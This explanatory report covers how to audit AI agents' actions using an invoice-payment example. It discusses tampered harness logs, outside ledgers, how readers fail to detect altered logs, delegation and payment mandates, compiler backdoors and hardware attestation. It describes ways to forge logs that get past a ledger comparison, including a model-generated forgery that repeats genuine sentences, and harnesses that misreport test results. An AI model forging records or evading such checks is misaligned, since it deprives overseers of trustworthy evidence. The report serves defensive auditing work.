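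The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming assistant, and modified the program to falsify its log while running. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, which reported that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the modified program had computed it from the false text.

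Another harness lost entries without any interference. SWE-agent, which is widely used in research on programming agents, rejects any reply that contains more than one tool call or an unsupported argument, then prompts the model for another. It logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of the 412 calls were missing.

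This was a design fault rather than fraud, but like PunkGo's practice of not logging refusals, it may leave an investigator with no trace of an attempted attack.

### Readers who had only the log

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false log by reading it carefully. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that changed data when it should only have simulated the change. The other six came from a public benchmark. They repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did another 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

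They copied 115 logs from the Claude runs and made one change in each copy. They removed an entry, rewrote one (turning a failed test into a passed one, for example), or inserted one for something that never happened. They improved the program that made the changes until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer pick out the altered version significantly more often than by chance when it compared both versions side by side. Three models and twenty people then judged the versions one at a time. Three people judged each version, and the majority verdict was used.

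| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found most of the alterations, but largely because it tended to report alterations whether or not there were any. The people were worse at finding them than any of the models.

In a different task, the models used the log and two pieces of outside evidence to name the software fault that the agent had been working on. They were correct in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overstated how well their evidence was supported. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and mark whether each was more than the agent's own word. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 87% of its quotations as more than the agent's word, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage found that 69% were.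 For Gemini, the figures were 96% and 41%. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a log should therefore not rely on its claim that the facts are well supported.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether aider's logs were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. It rejected all 14 logs with the invented paragraph about passing tests, because they contained no test output to support it. A more capable reader might notice more such inconsistencies, but no reader could detect a forgery without any from the log alone.

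### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

A harness can write anything in its log, but to get work done it has to call the model and act on its environment. Dai and colleagues recorded both activities independently. One program sat between the harness and the model and recorded every request and reply. Another recorded every process that started on the machine and every file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness. The ledger had its own hash chain and timestamps from an outside source.

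The auditor's software looks for messages that appear in only one of the two records. If a message is only in the ledger, the harness left it out of the log, and if it is only in the log, somebody invented or altered it. On aider's 28 falsified runs, this comparison found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions.

A fairer test used 115 altered logs from the DeepSeek runs, which nobody had looked at when writing the comparison rules. The software examined each log without seeing the original and found 109 of the 115 alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 inventions.

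The false alarms in this test are harder to interpret because the researchers added some of the rules' exemptions after seeing the logs. The rules need exemptions because some harnesses legitimately log text that never went to the model. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the software flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. The later exemptions reduced that number to one.

The researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before running the GPT-5.5 tasks. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 clean logs. It reported omissions in 15 of the clean logs, all from SWE-agent, and these were real omissions of tool calls that the harness had dropped. When the researchers later added the two remaining harnesses under the same rules, the software found 52 of 56 alterations and reported no invented or rewritten entries in the 56 clean logs.

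### What a clean result is worth

An auditor can use these rates to work out how much a clean verdict should change their estimate of the chance that somebody altered the log. Suppose the auditor initially puts that chance at 10%. Among 1,000 such logs, 100 would be altered and 900 unaltered.

Claude Sonnet 5 flags 49% of altered logs and 5% of clean ones. If 100 of 1,000 logs were altered, it would pass 51 altered logs and 855 clean ones. About 5.6% of the 906 logs that passed would be altered, so a pass lowers the chance that a log is altered only from 10% to about 5.6%.

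The ledger comparison missed 2 of 66 alterations, or 3%. At that rate, it would pass about 3 of the 100 altered logs and all 900 clean ones, so the chance that a log that passes was altered is about 0.3%. The test was small, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate. If the comparison missed 10% of alterations, that chance would be 1.1%.

If Claude Sonnet 5 flags a log, the probability that the log was altered rises to 52%. If Gemini flags it, the probability rises only to 18%, so most of the logs Gemini flags would be clean. The ledger comparison raised no false alarms about invented or rewritten entries in 84 clean logs, but its actual false-alarm rate could be 3.5%. At that rate, an alarm would mean a 75% chance of alteration, so an auditor should still look at the entry that caused it.

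The calculation holds only for the kinds of alteration tested in the experiment, which were single changes to the logs of programming tasks lasting at most seven minutes. A forger who understands the comparison will choose a change it cannot detect. If half of all forgers could do that, a clean result from the ledger would leave a suspicion of 5.4%, hardly better than with Claude Sonnet 5 reading only the log.

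### What an outside ledger can miss

Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and had it try to slip one false entry into each of 100 logs. The 65 attempts that used newly written text all failed, but the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log all succeeded, because the software checked only that the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. In a payment log, a forger could copy a genuine "transfer accepted" entry to make one payment look like two. A stricter version, in which each genuine message could account for only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

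The harness doesn't send the last tool result of a run back to the model, so the ledger has no copy of it and the comparison can't detect changes to it. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test changed a failed test to a passed one in this last result. If the invoice agent's run ends as soon as the bank replies, a change to the bank's reply would be missed for the same reason. The comparison also ignores prompts that the harness writes.

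Recording the model's messages doesn't expose a false log if the harness also gives the model the false information. The researchers modified a harness to report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its log, so the log matched the recorded messages. But the other half of the ledger had recorded each program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. The exit codes revealed the false reports in all 11 runs where there was a failed test to hide, and produced no false alarms in 14 runs where the harness reported results accurately. For the invoice agent, the bank's record of the transfer would serve the same purpose.

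The independent ledger can also be wrong. On one run, a log full of unusual characters crashed both recording programs, and the researchers had to rebuild that part of the ledger from files on disk. A gap in the ledger makes a true log entry look invented. A mismatch therefore shows only that one of the two records is wrong, and finding out which may take a third record.

Collusion is more serious, because a firm that runs both the agent and the ledger can rewrite the agent's log and the ledger so that they agree. To check for this, the researchers asked the model provider for its stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs on the first three harnesses, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. A firm that wants to rely on its provider's copies should find out in advance which calls the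 provider stores and for how long.

### Who can keep the second record

The invoice firm already deals with several organisations that could serve as second writers. Each sees a different part of the run.

| Second writer | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The exact context it received and the reply it sent | That the harness carried out the reply, or told the model the truth |
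| Tool gateway | Each tool call that passed through it, with its arguments | Calls that went around it |
| Bank | The amount, destination and time of each transfer | Why the payment was made, or whether the agent or a person ordered it |
| Mail server | Which messages and attachments arrived or left | Whether the agent read them |

As with checkpoints, the second record is best kept by a party that the firm does not control. The firm's own gateway is useful for finding bugs, but a supplier who suspects the firm of cheating would give more weight to the bank's record. The model provider is independent of the firm, but it has a stake in any dispute over whether its model was at fault.

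Some proposals would have whoever keeps the independent record sign a receipt for each action. In *Agent Receipts*, an open specification maintained by Otto Jongerius, the platform that runs the agent holds the signing key. *Notarized Agents* (2026) instead gives the key to the service that receives the agent's request. A firm that holds the signing key itself could issue a receipt for a payment it never made. If the bank signed the receipt, the firm could use it to show a supplier what the bank accepted, and the supplier wouldn't have to trust the firm's log.

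Like the agent's own log, a second record has to contain enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording an action and recording enough to reconstruct it. If the bank's statement showed forty supplier payments as one total, the auditor could confirm that money left the account but not that 48,200 euros went to the right place.

The auditor should then check that every transfer on the bank's statement has an entry in the agent's log, and that every payment in the log has a transfer on the statement. Checking only the log's entries against the statement, as people tend to do, would never reveal the payment that the harness left out.

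### Writing the evidence before the agent acts

Comparing records finds a missing entry after the money has gone. A firm can also prevent the agent from acting until there is evidence of the action. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that checks every tool call against six conditions, one of which concerns evidence. Before the gateway allows a call, it records the action, its parameters, who was acting, the policy version and the decision in an append-only store. If it cannot reach the store, it refuses the call.

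Muruaga concludes that the resulting record is complete because no action runs without evidence. This holds only for actions that go through the gateway, and only if nobody has compromised the gateway or the store, an assumption built into the design. Detecting the loss of the newest entries in the store's hash chain also requires checkpoints kept outside the store. The published delay, at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of checks, excludes the time taken to write to the store.

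Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested how one such system, Oathpost, behaves when parts of it fail. Oathpost decides whether an agent's tool calls may proceed, and it saves each decision to a database before telling the client. Shaw introduced 13 kinds of fault by crashing, freezing, disconnecting, slowing or filling up parts of the system, then compared the database with what the clients had been told. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received had an entry in the database.

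For comparison, Shaw changed one ordinary performance setting so that the database confirmed each entry slightly before it was on disk. When the database crashed, it lost entries in all five runs, seven in total. The clients had already received those decisions and could have acted on them. Every hash chain still verified, so an auditor could not have detected the loss from the chains.

Writing first can instead leave the log with actions that never happened. In 287 cases Oathpost recorded a decision but the client got no answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline, when a strictly configured client would already have refused the call. An entry for the 48,200 euro payment would therefore prove only that the system had allowed it, and the auditor would still need the bank's statement to know whether it was made.

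The overhead is modest for an agent that pays invoices. On a laptop, Oathpost handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while keeping delays within half a second for 99% of them. The default configuration matters more, because Oathpost's client software, as shipped, lets a call proceed when it gets no answer and leaves a note in a local file. A firm that wants to block unrecorded payments has to choose the strict setting for its payment agent.

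### Estimating what every log missed

Sometimes every record is incomplete, and an auditor wants to know how much is missing from all of them. A method biologists use to count fish in a lake works here too. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. If few are, the lake must hold many more fish than they have caught.

Suppose the agent's log and the gateway's log together contain 80 actions, and a separate record of the end state (the changes still visible in the supplier file and the bank account) contains 60. If 48 actions are in both the logs and the record, the logs contain 48/60, or 80%, of the visible changes. If the logs also contain 80% of all other actions, the total is 100. The logs and the record together contain 92 different actions, so about 8 are missing from both.

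Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly killing the programs that forwarded the logs. The method gives a range as well as an estimate, and the range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems. If all 23 were counted as failures, the success rate would be 89.7%, just below the 90% standard set in advance.

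The accuracy of the range depended on the end-state record. With only the two logs, the range was right in 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs had lost entries in the same outages, so their agreement was little evidence of what was missing from both.

The method assumes that the logs and the end state miss actions independently of each other, and the result gives no sign when they don't. In one simulation, the logs lost entries only a fifth more often for actions that left no visible change. The range then contained the true number in 19% of trials, though it was almost as narrow as before. In another test, the agent used a tool that ran many operations in a single call, which the logs recorded as one action, and the range contained the true number only 76% of the time.

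This makes the estimate useful for gauging how many log entries a firm loses to crashes and outages. It works poorly against fraud, because a thief doesn't delete entries at random. A thief would remove the one incriminating payment from every record within reach, and an auditor who estimated that eight actions were missing couldn't tell whether that payment was among them.

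## Evidence of who instructed and authorized the agent

Even if the auditor has matched every payment to the bank's statement, the 48,200 euros could have gone to a thief using the clerk's password or to an accomplice of the clerk. The auditor therefore needs to know who gave the instruction, whether that person was entitled to give it, and whether it covered a payment to this account.

South, Marro and colleagues argued in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025) that other people should be able to verify who authorized an agent. Such verification is usually built on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where users decide whether an app may read their calendar.

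### How a delegation leaves a record

The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identities of running programs, is writing guidance on using OAuth for agents. It adopted a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and replaced it in September 2026 with a version called AIMS. Under this guidance, a delegation at the invoice firm would work as follows.

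1. The agent works out that it needs permission to pay the supplier, and sends the clerk's browser to the authorization server.
2. The clerk signs in there, preferably with a passkey, a key on the clerk's own device that a fake website cannot collect. The server shows what the agent is asking for, and the clerk approves it.
3. The server logs the approval and sends the agent a one-time code.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token. It has to prove its own identity to do so, which makes a stolen code useless on its own. The agent never handles the clerk's password.
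5. The token identifies the agent, the clerk, the service it is meant for and the permitted actions, and it has an expiry time.
6. The agent presents the token with its payment request. The payment service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, makes the payment and logs both.

An auditor can then trace the payment back to the token, the token to the approval, and the approval to a sign-in.

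How much this proves depends on how narrow the permission is. Access tokens typically work for many transactions, so the clerk may have approved nothing more specific than "make payments until 6 p.m." The IETF draft *AI-Auth* (July 2026 version) also describes transaction tokens, which are valid for one transaction with fixed details. A thief who finds one in a log file cannot use it to send a larger sum. But the agent or the payment service obtains this token after the clerk's approval, so the clerk may never have seen the amount in it. To prove that the clerk approved the account number, the firm has to include the number in the request at step 2, which an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows.

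### Confirmations in the agent's own window

Many agents ask for confirmation in the chat window and log the click. The IETF draft states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires the agent to tie them to a grant from the authorization server. The harness both displays the button and writes the log entry, so the entry shows only that the harness recorded a click under the clerk's name. A bug could record a click that never happened, or an employee could add one afterwards. A grant is stronger evidence because the clerk approves it on a system that the agent doesn't run and that keeps its own record. The server can send the approval request to the clerk's phone, so the clerk doesn't have to open a browser each time.

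The rule requiring approval also has to be enforced outside the model. Muruaga notes that "always ask before deleting" is only a prompt instruction, which a model can ignore, whereas a gateway can refuse any call that lacks an approval. If the rule appears only in the prompt, the auditor can conclude that the firm wanted approvals, but not that the agent needed one to make a payment.

Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each payment, including its amount and account number. Zhao and colleagues prove, as a corollary, that if the independent records don't show such an approval for some payment, no sound rule, meaning one that never gives a wrong verdict, can find that the agent complied.

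As in the proof about unlogged payments, the records can be identical whether the clerk approved the account ending in 7731 or nobody approved it and the harness logged a confirmation anyway.

The corollary also applies when the server recorded an approval but left out a value the policy requires. For example, a grant that reads "48,200 euros to this supplier" cannot establish that anyone approved payment to the account ending in 7731.

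### What AIMS requires and leaves open

AIMS requires tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions. Each log must record at least the agent, the person it acted for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier for matching records across systems. Zhao and colleagues point out that this list omits the action's arguments. The invoice firm could meet the minimum with an entry that records that the agent had permission to call the payment tool for the clerk at 9:14, but not where the money went.

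The draft also doesn't cover how an agent turns an instruction into a request for permission, a step the July text declares out of scope. The clerk told the agent to pay approved invoices on their due dates but never mentioned an account number, which the agent supplied. The text says that mid-task confirmations may need further design work because the existing protocol for phone approvals doesn't fit them well. Each firm has to write its own policy and decide what counts as compliance.

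Another Internet-Draft, *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), would partly close the first gap. It lets the agent attach a hash of the user's original prompt to its request, and lets the server copy the hash into the token for later audits. This would expose anyone who substituted a different instruction after the payment. However, the hash is optional. The agent also supplies it, so a corrupted agent could attach the hash of a prompt the clerk never wrote. The clerk would notice only if they saw the prompt on the server's screen.

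AIMS is still a draft, so the word "must" in it binds only those who choose to implement it.

### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may pay. Banks, card networks and payment processors can check it for themselves. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

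The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines one mandate for what the agent may buy and another for the payment. A user who is present sees the final purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model, and approves it there. A user who will be away approves an open mandate in advance, with limits such as a maximum amount, a list of payees or a total budget. The open mandate contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds a purchase within the limits, it signs a closed mandate with its private key and presents both mandates.

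In the example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification, the open mandate allows the agent to spend up to $200 at a shop called Demo Merchant and expires after an hour. The agent signs a closed mandate for $199 thirteen seconds after the open mandate is issued. The closed mandate contains a hash of the offer that the merchant signed, and the receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute these hashes to confirm that the offer, the payment and the receipt belong together.

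AP2 accepts signatures from trusted "agent providers" as well as from users, and the key in the example's open mandate is labelled as a provider's. A provider's signature shows that the provider vouches for the user's approval, so the auditor also needs the provider's sign-in records. AP2 also allows a single company to run the agent, the trusted surface and the payment processing. If that company is under audit, its mandates are no more independent as evidence than a click in a chat window.

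Mastercard and Google have developed a related record called Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines a user's consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. The alliance is working on standards for both.

On 17 September 2026, Mastercard launched a virtual card for agents that lets cardholders limit how much an agent spends and at which shops, or require their approval for each purchase. Visa was still deploying its own product (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or fraudulent purchase, Mastercard referred to Verifiable Intent but did not say who would bear the loss. *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that by November the card networks were competing to set the authorization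 rules for agents that pay business invoices.

Many purchases will have no mandate. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, mandates apply only if both the business and the platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

### The invoice payment with a mandate

AP2 identifies a payee by an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website. It has no field for the payee's bank account. So even if the clerk had personally signed a mandate for 48,200 euros to the supplier, and the bank had checked it before paying, the bank would have had no account field to check the payment against.

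| Question | Mandate with amount and payee | Mandate that also has the account number |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone with the clerk's key approve 48,200 euros for this supplier? | Settled | Settled |
| Did the agent pay the approved amount? | Settled | Settled |
| Did the approval cover the account ending in 7731? | Open | Settled |
| Was it the clerk who used the key? | Open | Open |
| Does the account belong to the supplier? | Open | Open |

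The standard mandate would have stopped a payment of 84,200 euros or one to a payee the clerk hadn't named, but not the fraud the auditor suspects, in which the amount and name are right and only the account is wrong.

AP2 allows new types of limit, so the firm and its bank could add one for the account number. But the clerk would probably copy the number from the supplier file, and if a thief had already changed the file, the clerk would sign the thief's number.

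A signature from the supplier would help more. AP2 has the merchant sign its offer but doesn't specify what the offer must contain, so a supplier could include its account number in a signed invoice. A thief who broke into the supplier's mailbox but didn't have its signing key could not forge that invoice. The firm would need to have obtained the supplier's public key before the break-in, and not by email.

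### Stolen credentials and dishonest insiders

The proof by Zhao and colleagues assumes that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. If a thief signs in as the clerk, the grant, the token and the bank's record will all identify the clerk.

Passkeys make such a theft harder. For the agent's own credentials, Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and require a link to a private key, so that a thief who copies a credential still cannot prove ownership of it. They warn against static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, because anyone who has a key can use it and the key doesn't identify who used it.

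To tell afterwards whether the clerk or a thief gave an approval, the auditor should check the server's sign-in log. An approval from an unfamiliar device while the clerk was on a flight suggests that a thief gave it. An approval from the clerk's usual laptop suggests that the clerk gave it, but less strongly, since a thief may have been controlling the laptop.

This evidence does not expose fraud by the clerk, because the clerk's grant is genuine. Firms traditionally have one person approve a payment and another make it, so that fraud requires both to collude. An agent can remove this protection if the clerk who instructs it also approves its requests, because one person then controls the whole payment even though the log shows two parties.

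### Approval without understanding

A grant of permission doesn't show what the approver understood. A clerk who has approved a hundred correct payments may approve the next without looking at the account number.

Zhao and colleagues note that approving every action separately may invite automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. They suggest granting authority for limited batches of actions, which an auditor can still check. But one changed account could easily go unnoticed in a batch of forty invoices, so the approval screen should highlight any new bank details.

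The firm should store the grant together with an exact record of what the screen showed. The auditor could then tell whether the new number was on the clerk's screen, and for how long. Nobody can read forty invoices in two seconds, but having them on screen for two minutes doesn't prove that the clerk read them.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

The invoice agent might delegate reading emails to a second agent. OAuth can record this delegation, but Muruaga points out that recording it doesn't limit what each agent may do. If the email reader receives the first agent's full permissions, it can make payments too.

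In Muruaga's design, a system outside the agents calculates the permissions at each step:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

S(pᵢ₋₁) is what the delegating agent may do, and S_role(pᵢ) is what the receiving agent's role allows. ⊓ keeps only the resources, actions and kinds of data that both permit, and combines their prohibitions. If the delegating agent may read emails, edit the supplier file and make payments, and the receiving agent's role covers reading emails and writing summaries, the receiving agent may only read emails. If the auditor traced a payment to the receiving agent, that would show that a control had failed.

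The design can also forbid combinations of permitted actions. For example, the firm could bar its agents from both changing bank details and making payments in the same session. That rule might not have blocked the 48,200 euro payment, because the account number changed the day before and the system tracks earlier actions only within a session.

Payment mandates don't cover such chains yet. AP2 leaves the passing of mandates between agents outside its current version.

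### When a person dictates the agent's decision

Sometimes it is doubtful that the agent made the decision at all. Suppose an insurer tells a customer that its agent assessed and refused a claim, when in fact a manager had already decided to refuse it and had the agent write the reasons. The customer cannot tell this from the refusal letter, because a language model can write arguments for a conclusion it was given. The agent's recorded reasoning is no better as evidence, since the model may have written it to fit the manager's decision.

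Whether other records reveal the manager depends on how the manager intervened.

| What the manager did | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Typed the decision into the agent's chat | The model provider's copy of the context |
| Entered the refusal personally, then asked the agent for reasons | The claims system's log of who entered it and when |
| Changed the agent's standing rules beforehand | The rules' version history |
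| Reran the agent until it refused | The provider's record of every run |
| Withheld a medical report that favoured the customer | The document store's log, though it wouldn't show why |
| Tried out wordings on a private account first | Probably none |

The claims system's log is useful only if the manager and the agent have separate logins. In the email case, the auditor could not tell who had sent a message because the account was shared. A manager could still use the agent's login to refuse a claim, but the provider would then have no earlier reply in which the model requested the refusal. If the provider's copies are complete, a refusal without such a reply did not come from the model.

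The order of events is also evidence of who made the decision. If the claims system recorded the refusal at 10:05 and the model first received the claim at 10:20, the agent cannot have made the decision. The reverse order does not prove that the agent made it, because the manager's view may have been in the file from the start.

An order can also look like ordinary evidence. The manager could add a note to the file, signed in the fraud team's name, saying that the customer's receipts appear to be forged. The provider's copy would contain the note, and the agent's reasons would follow from it. The auditor would have to ask the fraud team whether it ever examined the receipts.

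## Proof that the approved code and model produced the output

Suppose the clerk did approve the 48,200 euro payment, and the money still went to the wrong account. The firm tells the auditor that it was running version 12 of its harness and a model it had tested and approved. Both names are in the log, but a modified harness would have written the same ones.

The model is usually harder to check than the harness because it runs on another company's machines. A company that resells access to models can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer official models and appeared in 187 research papers. The auditors tested which model was answering, and 45.83% of the endpoints they evaluated failed. A provider may also run the right model badly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool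 calls from some companies serving Kimi K2, an open model, were only 61% to 72% similar to those from a reference implementation.

The auditor has to show that the files on the machine were the version the firm approved, that the running program came from those files, and that this program produced the payment request.

### From source code to the program on disk

Programmers review source code, but a computer runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from the source. A developer's signature on a release shows that someone with the developer's key signed that binary, but not that it was compiled from the reviewed source code. In the attack that SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, disclosed in 2020, intruders altered the build system so that it added malicious code during compilation. The company then signed the result and shipped it as an ordinary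 update.

A reproducible build lets other people check that the published source produced the released binary. The developer publishes the source along with the exact compiler, libraries and settings, and removes anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and the order of files. Anyone who repeats the build should get the same binary, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. If an intruder altered the official release by corrupting only the developer's build system, its hash would differ from the one that several independent builders get.

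Many harnesses are written in Python or JavaScript, which developers usually distribute as source code, so the harness's own code is easy to compare. But a harness also needs an interpreter and often hundreds of third-party packages, so the invoice firm should approve a hash of the whole installation, including the standing prompt and configuration files.

### A compiler that adds what the source does not show

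Independent builders who use the same compiler may all get the same corrupted binary. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how this could happen in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler that adds a secret password to the Unix login program.

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the login program and adds the password while compiling it.
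2. The attacker adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into any new copy of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary, and puts the original source back.

Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler finds nothing wrong. But the installed compiler still adds the password, and if somebody recompiles the compiler from its clean source, the new copy adds it too. A compiler corrupted this way could recognise a payment program and make it replace one account number with another.

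David A. Wheeler's reply is to use a second compiler, as he set out in a 2005 paper and at length in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. To check a suspect compiler with binary A and published source S, the checker also needs T, a compiler from an unrelated developer.

1. Compile S with T. The resulting compiler, B₁, consists of different instructions from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as S specifies.
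2. Compile S again, this time with B₁, to get B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

If A has no hidden changes and was built from S by compiling itself, then A and B₁ are two translations of the same source. They should produce the same output when they compile S, so B₂ should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, B₂ will lack them and will not match A.

T can be a poor compiler and even contain malicious code, as long as it translates S correctly and has no matching hidden change. The compilers must also give the same output every time, since otherwise a harmless difference would look like an attack. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under his assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source,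 so the method would not detect a backdoor written openly in S.

### Signed model weights

A model's weights come from a training run, not from source code that can be compiled again. The run may cost millions, and repeating it would probably produce slightly different weights. In practice, the firm can only record exactly which weights it approved and check that nobody has changed them.

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software. The software hashes every file in the model and signs a manifest of the file names and hashes. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The signer can use an ordinary private key or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to a login and records it in a public append-only log. A developer who monitors that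 log can spot signatures that someone else made in the developer's name.

Like any comparison with an approved copy, this check detects only changes made after approval. It also requires the files, which a firm that calls a closed model over the internet never has. Such a firm has approved only the model's name, and the provider decides which weights that name refers to.

### Remote attestation, step by step

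Signature checks normally run on the machine under audit, so someone who controls that machine can make it report that every check succeeded. With remote attestation, the report comes from hardware instead. The processor contains a private key that ordinary software cannot read, and the manufacturer has certified the matching public key.

1. **The machine measures its software as it starts.** Before each component runs, the one before it computes its hash and adds that to a hash chain, whose latest value sits in a protected register. Software can extend the chain but cannot set the register to a value of its choice, so a corrupted component cannot erase the measurement taken before it ran.
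2. **The verifier sends a challenge.** This is a fresh random number. The verifier might be the auditor's software or a customer's.
3. **The hardware signs a report.** The report contains the measurements and the random number. An operator cannot reuse a clean report from yesterday, because it contains yesterday's number.
4. **The verifier checks the signature.** It follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and rejects firmware versions with known flaws.
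5. **The verifier compares the measurements with expected values.** If the release has a reproducible build, the auditor can work out these values from the source code instead of accepting the firm's figures.

On recent server processors, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX apply this to a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents and encrypts its memory so that other software on the same server cannot read it. The harness and the software that serves the model could both run inside the virtual machine.

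Most of the model's arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the H100 generation onwards, can sign a report about their identity, firmware and security settings. This report doesn't identify the model, because the virtual machine sends the weights later, over an encrypted connection. The auditor needs the CPU's report as well as the GPU's to cover the whole computation.

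Even two good reports describe only how the software started. If an attacker exploits a flaw at noon and changes the running program in memory, a report issued at one o'clock may still contain the same start-up measurements. The reports also do not automatically cover data loaded after the start, such as the weights and the supplier file. For the weights, a firm can fix this by putting their expected hash into the measured code and having that code refuse any others. If the standing prompt is stored in a database outside the measured image, it needs the same treatment, because an employee could otherwise rewrite it without affecting the report. The day's invoices change too often for their hashes to be put in the code, and genuine software will pass any hidden text in them to the model.

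The reports also aren't linked to any particular payment. To link them, the measured program can create a key pair inside the virtual machine, have the hardware include the public key in its report, and sign every output with the private key. The auditor can then tell that the payment request came from a machine that had started with the approved software.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

Attestation depends on hardware whose secrets even its owner can't extract. In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on current server hardware, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Together, these showed that someone with physical access could defeat the protections on Intel and AMD processors, and in some cases produce false reports that a verifier would accept. TEE.fail reported that its results also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

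Intel and AMD responded that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks, and AMD said it had no plans for a mitigation. Data centres still use the affected generations of processors in 2026, so an auditor has to ask who could have had physical access to the machine.

For the invoice firm, the strength of attestation as evidence depends on whom the auditor suspects. If the auditor suspects an internet thief or one of the firm's clerks, attestation is still strong evidence, provided the server is in a well-guarded data centre. It is much weaker if the auditor suspects the company that runs the data centre, because that company can open the machine. For the same reason, a firm that keeps the server in its own office will find it harder to convince a supplier.

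### What a signed response does not prove

A model provider could sign each reply even without special hardware. Guan's proposal, AEX, adds a signature to the ordinary reply from a provider's API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the model. The provider's software writes the request and the reply in a standard form, hashes both, and signs the hashes together. When a model sends its reply in pieces, AEX builds a hash chain that starts from the request and adds each piece in order, so the customer can detect a missing, added or rearranged piece. If a company between the customer and the provider legitimately changes the request, for example by filling in a default setting, it can sign a receipt for the change.

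With such a signature, the invoice firm could show that the provider had answered this exact request with a call to pay the account ending in 7731. An employee could not have forged that reply without the provider's signing key. The firm also wouldn't have to rely on the provider having kept its own copy.

Guan is unusually frank about the limits. An AEX signature does not prove any of the following:

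- that the reply is true
- that the provider added no hidden prompt, document search or policy system
- which weights or hardware produced the reply
- that the changes made by accepted intermediaries were correct, reasonable or as small as possible
- that the customer could see every intermediate version of the reply

A dishonest provider could therefore run a cheaper model and sign its replies, and every signature would be valid. In Guan's words, the attestation would prove only that "*that issuer* signed the relation" between the request and the reply. The customer also has to decide which issuers to trust, since anyone can publish a key and sign with it.

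Guan presents AEX as a complement to hardware attestation. If the measured program in a protected virtual machine creates the signature, that signature links a particular reply to a specific set of software. So far, AEX is a prototype that has run only in local tests.

### Proving that a decision followed a fixed rule

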